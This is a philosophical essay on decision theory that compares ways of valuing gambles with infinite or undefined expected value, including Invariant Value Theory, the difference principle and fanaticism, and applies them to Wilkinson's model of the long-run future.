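Colyvan and Hájek, and later Meacham, suggested a version of relative expectation theory that uses only odds and payoffs. Instead of subtracting payoffs in the same state, it sorts each gamble's payoffs from worst to best and subtracts those at the same rank. Let v_X(P) be the payoff a fraction P of the way up the sorted list for X, so that v_X(0.5) is the median. X is then better than Y by

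∫₀¹ (v_X(P) − v_Y(P)) dP

whenever this integral exists. On this method W, SP1 and SP2 are equally good, and W* is 0.05 better than SP1 or SP2. The average of SP1 and SP2 is 0.95 better than W*, so the method has to deny the premise about averages. As Wilkinson points out, it is also silent, like Colyvan's original version, between a Pasadena-like gamble and a sure 0.

Wilkinson's Invariant Value Theory, the rival on which the symmetric St. Petersburg game is worth 0, fills many of these gaps. Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, introduced the theory, which values a gamble at

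IV(X) = lim ∫ v_X(P) dP, taken from ε to 1 − ε, as ε → 0.

This agrees with weak expected value whenever that value exists and is finite. To compare gambles that have no such value of their own, Wilkinson puts v_X(P) − v_Y(P) inside the integral. The result respects stochastic dominance, because the sorted payoffs of a dominating gamble are at least as high at every rank and higher at some.

Wilkinson argues that the calculation should trim both ends equally, rather than, say, trimming the top twice as fast, because equal trimming is the only trimming method that values every symmetric gamble at its centre. That is a good reason for someone who already thinks such gambles have that value, but Lauwers and Vallentyne don't think so.

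### Independence

Invariant Value Theory gives extra verdicts, but it violates a standard axiom called Independence. Under this axiom, X is at least as good as Y exactly when a chance p of X, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of Y, with C otherwise, so the shared chance of C should not affect the comparison.

An example (worked out here, not taken from Wilkinson) shows how the theory violates it. Let Z be a prize that exceeds x with probability 1/x, for every x from 1 upwards. Let X be a fair toss between winning Z and losing Z. It is symmetric, so its invariant value is 0 and it is as good as nothing. Let C be a certain loss of Z. Now compare two mixtures:

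- **Half X, half C:** the sorted payoffs are −0.75/P up to P = 0.75, and 0.25/(1 − P) above that.
- **Half nothing, half C:** they are −0.5/P up to P = 0.5, and 0 above that.

Subtract the payoffs in the second mixture from those in the first, and the integral approaches

−¾ log ¾ + ¼ log ¼ + ½ log ½ ≈ −0.48.

So the theory ranks the mixture with X below the mixture with nothing by 0.48, although X and nothing are equally good. Sorting causes this, because adding C changes which payoffs are subtracted from which.

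Wilkinson defends the theory by proving that any theory that obeys Independence without exception must give up other conditions that together look equally plausible.

The difference principle preserves at least one direction of Independence, provided both mixtures give C in the same states, with the same payoff in each state. This result is also not in the paper. Suppose X is at least as good as Y, and an independent event with probability p decides whether the player gets X or Y rather than C. The mixtures differ by X−Y when the event happens and by 0 otherwise. Over N plays, the event happens about pN times. For any small margin δ, the average of X−Y over those plays is very likely to be at least −δ as N grows. The other plays add zeros, which can only bring a negative average closer to 0. So the mixture with X is at least as good as the mixture with Y.

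The argument doesn't establish the other half, from the mixtures back to X and Y. It also fails if each mixture has its own St. Petersburg game in place of C, because the two games don't cancel and the mixtures may be incomparable.

### Keeping both Independence and stochastic dominance

In *Symmetries of Value*, Zachary Goodsell (2025) defends a theory that has both Independence and stochastic dominance as axioms, with no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be. Goodsell also assumes that every two gambles are comparable, and cites a proof that these axioms are consistent with each other. So nobody has to give up stochastic dominance merely because value is unbounded.

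Goodsell then adds two symmetry principles. Shifting or rescaling all payoffs should leave the ranking of gambles unchanged, and reversing the sign of every payoff should reverse it. These principles help fix the value of a game that pays (−2)^n when the first heads comes on flip n, even though its interval value is [−∞,∞]. The game is an even chance of −2 or of the same game with all payoffs multiplied by −2. If it were better than −½, the multiplied game would be worse than 1, so an even chance of −2 or the multiplied game would be worse than −½. But that even chance is the original game, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if the game is worse than −½. Since any two gambles are comparable, the game must be worth exactly −½.

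With a further assumption about continuity, the Pasadena game is worth log 2, as it is for Easwaran. The Arroyo game, which has no weak expected value, is also worth log 2. Lauwers and Vallentyne can't use the same proofs, because they don't assume that every two gambles are comparable.

Goodsell identifies a gamble with its odds and payoffs from the start, and notes that Seidenfeld and colleagues and Lauwers and Vallentyne reject this. His theory therefore has to deny the premise about averages too. Independence doesn't imply that premise, because it concerns tossing a coin to decide which gamble to play, whereas the average gives the player half of each gamble's payoff. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between these two arrangements when the gambles are ordinary. But a toss between SP1 and SP2 has the St. Petersburg odds, so on Goodsell's theory it is as good as W and worse than half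 of each. Lauwers and Vallentyne can't preserve the indifference either. On their theory the two arrangements are incomparable, because the payoff from half of each is 2^n − 1 above or below the payoff from the toss, with equal chance.

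## What the theory says about enormous stakes and the long-run future

A risk-neutral person prefers a one in a billion chance of 200 billion to a sure payoff of 100, because the gamble has an expected value of 200, even though it almost certainly pays nothing. Many people find this hard to accept. If value has no upper limit, a large enough prize can make up for any smaller chance or larger sure payoff. Fanaticism is the view that any modest certain payoff is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff.

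Lauwers and Vallentyne's theory is fanatical because it is risk neutral. It ranks a tiny chance of a large enough payoff above a modest payoff that is certain, and they give no separate argument for this preference. Long-run averages don't make it look much more sensible. If a gamble has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, someone who took it a billion times would still have about a 37% chance of never winning.

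The arguments for fanaticism come from other work. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a person with one year to live who can swap it for a ticket that very probably gives ten years of life, but otherwise kills at once. As Francis explains in *Summary*, a short account of their paper, each further ticket multiplies the prize by ten and slightly lowers the chance of survival. If each ticket has a 99.9% chance of success, every extra one looks like a good trade, but after 10,000 tickets the chance of death is more than 99.99%. Anyone who accepts each trade and thinks that "better than" is transitive must accept the whole series.

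Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that stopping somewhere along the series makes rankings depend on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt. Suppose someone prefers a 51% chance of saving n lives to a 50% chance of saving N + n, where N is far larger than n. In the 50% of cases where both options succeed, n of the lives saved could be in a distant galaxy, where somebody else rescues them whatever this person does. Without that rescue, the choice is between a 1% chance of saving n and a 50% chance of saving N, and the second is obviously better. The difference principle doesn't allow the ranking to reverse in this way, because subtracting one option from the other cancels whatever happens under both.

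One way to avoid fanaticism is to cap utility, which Sprenger and Heesen favour. Another is to give up risk neutrality, but mild risk aversion only makes the required prize larger. If a payoff counts only as its square root, a one in a billion chance of a prize still beats a sure 100 once the prize exceeds 10^20. Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities could avoid fanaticism altogether. According to a *Summary* of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney recommends a middle position to sceptics, on which incomplete preferences can be neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. Lauwers and Vallentyne also allow gambles to be incomparable, but not when both have finite expected values.

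### Finite, undefined and infinite stakes

Many claims about enormous stakes need only ordinary expected value. For example, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would cut existential risk from AI by at least 0.001 percentage points. On their main estimate of 10^24 future lives, that makes each $100 worth a trillion lives in expectation. Their numbers are disputable, but they are finite, so the expected value is finite too.

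The expected value may not be finite when there is no largest scenario. Greaves and MacAskill observe that the largest scenario with any probability tends to dominate the expected value. By their figures, a 0.01% chance that biological humanity fills the Milky Way contributes 10^32 lives. Suppose the scenarios never end, and each is 1,000 times as large as the last but only 100 times less likely. Every payoff is finite, but each scenario contributes ten times as much as the one before, so the total is infinite. If the scenarios can be either good or bad, the expected value may be undefined. Lauwers and Vallentyne's theory is meant for gambles like these.

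Francis points out that people who accept fanaticism seem bound to prefer any chance, however small, of infinitely many good years to any finite number for certain. That conclusion doesn't follow from Lauwers and Vallentyne's theory, which excludes infinite payoffs.

### A model of the distant future

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that the expected value of the real future is undefined, at least for people who add up the value of all lives and count them equally whenever they occur. He is not persuaded by the simple argument that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game with moral value as the prize, because one can be open to every possible outcome without assigning a nonzero probability to every possible game.

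The better argument starts from a model of life in the future beyond our specific predictions. Life exists in clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe prevents a disaster in one from reaching the others. Each year, each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding a new one. The more clusters there are, the less likely they are to all die out. Total value is proportional to the combined number of years the clusters last, and a fair coin decides whether those years are good or bad on average.

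The exact probabilities are complicated, so Wilkinson replaces them with a simpler gamble, the Aquila game, whose probability density is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|), with a and b positive.

The chance of a payoff larger in size than x falls only like 1/√x, so making x 100 times larger makes that chance only ten times smaller. The expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, so the expected value is undefined. In a skewed version, the constant a is larger on one side than on the other, which makes good futures more likely than bad ones, or the reverse.

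Wilkinson argues that any chance of an Aquila game, however small, leaves the whole future without an expected value. Perhaps the clusters can't keep multiplying, or a physical catastrophe could strike all of them at once, but Wilkinson replies that we don't know this.

The model is more sensitive to its assumptions than that reply suggests. Wilkinson uses the Aquila game whenever clusters reproduce at least as fast as they die, but the underlying formula has tails that heavy only when the two rates are exactly equal. If there is one cluster at the start and reproduction is 1% slower than death, the expected payoff is finite, at 100 times the average life of a cluster. If reproduction is 1% faster, there is about a 1% chance that the clusters never die out, and the payoff is then infinite. So the model can produce any of the three kinds of stakes, depending on a small difference between two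 unknown rates.

### Wilkinson's five test cases

Wilkinson tests theories on five choices, which simplify decisions that people might actually face:

- **No Change:** two breakfast cereals both lead to the same Aquila game.
- **Improving the Present:** saving a child adds a fixed benefit s to every outcome.
- **Improving the Future:** a political campaign makes it slightly likelier that the future will be good if humanity survives.
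- **Reducing Extinction Risk:** an intervention raises the chance of getting the Aquila game at all, instead of 0.
- **Multifarious Changes:** an option has several of these effects at once.

Expected value gives no verdict on any of these gambles. Neither does weak expected value, because the average payoff of repeated Aquila games never settles. The average of n Aquila plays is spread about n times as widely as one play. Wilkinson describes the average as just as spread out as a single play, but that is true of payoffs whose tails fall like 1/x.

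Relative expectation theory, in the version that matches payoffs by rank, gives the intuitive answer in the first three cases. It fails in the last two, where changing the chance of survival again produces infinity minus infinity. Wilkinson concludes that both theories are inadequate and that Invariant Value Theory can rank all five pairs. This theory trims both ends of the sorted payoffs equally.

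Some of its rankings are odd, though, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. Let p be the chance of survival, and let g and h be the chances that a surviving future is good or bad. Option A has p = 80%, g = 60% and h = 40%, while B has p = 50%, g = 70% and h = 30%. If the size of the future had any upper limit, however high, expected value would be proportional to p(g − h). That is 0.16 for A and 0.20 for B, so B would be better. Without a limit, the payoff at a distance u from the top of the sorted list is roughly proportional to (pg/u)², and the loss at the same distance from the bottom to (ph/u)². After trimming ε from each end, the total is roughly proportional to

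p²(g² − h²)/ε = p²(g − h)/ε,

since g + h = 1. Now A scores 0.128 and B only 0.10, and dividing by an ever smaller ε makes A infinitely better.

Giving up risk neutrality also makes all five cases tractable. Wilkinson considers a utility function that flattens out for very large gains and losses, and offers the square root as an example. The square root is not quite flat enough, because the expected utility of the gains alone then involves adding up a/v over all large v, and that total is infinite. A cube root works, but because it has no ceiling, it still leads to fanaticism and gives infinite expected utility to a St. Petersburg game with prizes of 8^n instead of 2^n. Wilkinson also objects that we would have to impose this attitude to risk on people who don't share it, and would be choosing it because of the options we happen to face.

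### Applying the difference principle

Wilkinson doesn't cite Lauwers and Vallentyne, whose difference principle combines the two theories that fail the test. Neither paper contains the verdicts below. The principle needs countably many states, so we round each future's value to the nearest whole unit. This changes any average by at most half a unit, which can't affect an infinite interval.

Suppose first that, in each state, one's choice changes the far future only in ways one intends. Choosing either cereal then leads to the same value in every state, so the two choices are equally good. Saving the child adds s in every state, so it is better by s than not saving the child. A sure present benefit therefore counts in full, however much the value of the future varies between states.

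The campaign turns some bad futures into good ones of the same size. In those states the difference in value is twice the size of the future, and in all others it is 0. This difference gamble has no losses and an infinite expected value, so its interval value is [∞,∞], which makes the campaign infinitely better.

Reducing extinction risk is harder to evaluate. If the intervention raises the chance of survival from q to p, the difference gamble pays out an Aquila game with probability p − q and 0 otherwise. The difference gamble's interval value is [−∞,∞], even if good futures are more likely than bad ones, so the options are incomparable. Survival is infinitely better if the future cannot be bad, since the difference is then never negative, or if the possible losses have a finite expected total.

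When an option has several effects, a fixed benefit or loss in the present does not affect how it compares with other options. An intervention that improves some futures and worsens none is infinitely better than doing nothing, even if it causes a large loss in the present. An intervention that also brings about additional bad futures, with Aquila's tails, is incomparable with doing nothing.

All this assumes that the choice doesn't change which future occurs. Greaves and MacAskill mention that even trivial acts tend to change who exists far into the future. Suppose that in a state where doing nothing leads to a future worth V, saving the child leads to one worth V′. The difference is then V′ − V + s. If V and V′ are independent, this difference has heavy tails on both sides and its interval is [−∞,∞], so saving the child is no longer better. Even a one in a trillion chance of such a change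 is enough for this result, since the tails stay heavy.

| Case | Matching by rank | Invariant Value Theory | Difference principle, same future | Difference principle, reshuffled future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Change | Equal | Equal | Equal | Incomparable |
| Improving the Present | Better by s | Better by s | Better by s | Incomparable |
| Improving the Future | Better | Better | Infinitely better | Incomparable |
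| Reducing Extinction Risk | No verdict | Depends on the skew | Incomparable if the future may be very bad | Incomparable |
| Multifarious Changes | No verdict | Ranks the options | Often incomparable | Incomparable |

The results in the last column are a serious weakness if ordinary choices reshuffle the far future. Lauwers and Vallentyne suspect that a restricted rule would make SP1 and SP2 equally good, and that rule could repair part of the weakness. Swapping V and V′ pairs states of equal probability, so the rule would make the two cereals equally good. If the resulting ranking is transitive, saving the child would again be better by s. Theories that rank options only by their odds and payoffs don't have this problem.

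### Why the tails matter

It may seem strange that a future with far better odds of being good than bad still has the interval value [−∞,∞]. The reason is that in a long series of Aquila plays, the largest payoff remains comparable in size to all the others put together. If it is a loss, the gains often don't make up for it. By a standard result about sums with such tails, the chance of a negative average approaches

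½ − (2/π) arctan(g − h)

as the number of plays grows. With odds of 60 to 40 in favour of a good future, this is about 37%. With odds of 99 to 1, it is still 0.64%. These negative averages also become larger in size without limit, so there is no level that the average is ever more likely to stay above.

The result is different when the tails fall like 1/x but are lopsided. If the gains have the heavier tail, the average rises by an amount that grows like the logarithm of the number of plays, while the spread around it stays about the same. The rise eventually exceeds the spread, so the interval is [∞,∞], or [−∞,−∞] if the losses have the heavier tail. In the Aquila game, the shift in the average and the spread both grow in proportion to the number of plays, so neither ever outgrows the other.

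Uncertainty about the cluster model can produce these lighter tails. Suppose someone is sure that clusters don't reproduce faster than they die, but spreads their confidence evenly over a range of reproduction rates up to the death rate. If reproduction falls short of the death rate by a fraction d, the total behaves like Aquila up to a size of about 1/d² and very rarely exceeds that size. A total above x therefore requires d to be below about 1/√x, which has a probability proportional to 1/√x. Given such a d, the probability that the total exceeds x is also proportional to 1/√x, as it is for Aquila. The overall probability of a total above x therefore falls like 1/x.

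The expected value is still undefined if the future can be good or bad, so Wilkinson's main worry remains. But the difference principle now ranks a higher chance of survival as infinitely better whenever good futures are more likely than bad ones, even if the choice reshuffles which future occurs. It ranks the campaign the same way. Only the cereals and the sure present benefit remain unranked after reshuffling. All of this depends on ruling out faster reproduction, because any chance of it reintroduces infinite payoffs.

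### Present benefits against the odds of a good future

When the difference principle ranks a change in these odds as infinitely better, no finite present benefit can outweigh it. Invariant Value Theory has the same consequence in a wider range of cases. Wilkinson finds that if the future is skewed towards good outcomes, the slightest increase in that skew or in the chance of survival is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. The extensions of expected value by Easwaran and Meacham that can rank such choices give the same result. Wilkinson compares the gain from improving the odds to a St. Petersburg game, which a risk-neutral theory must rank above every finite sum. Wilkinson suspects that no faithful extension of expected value theory can avoid the result.
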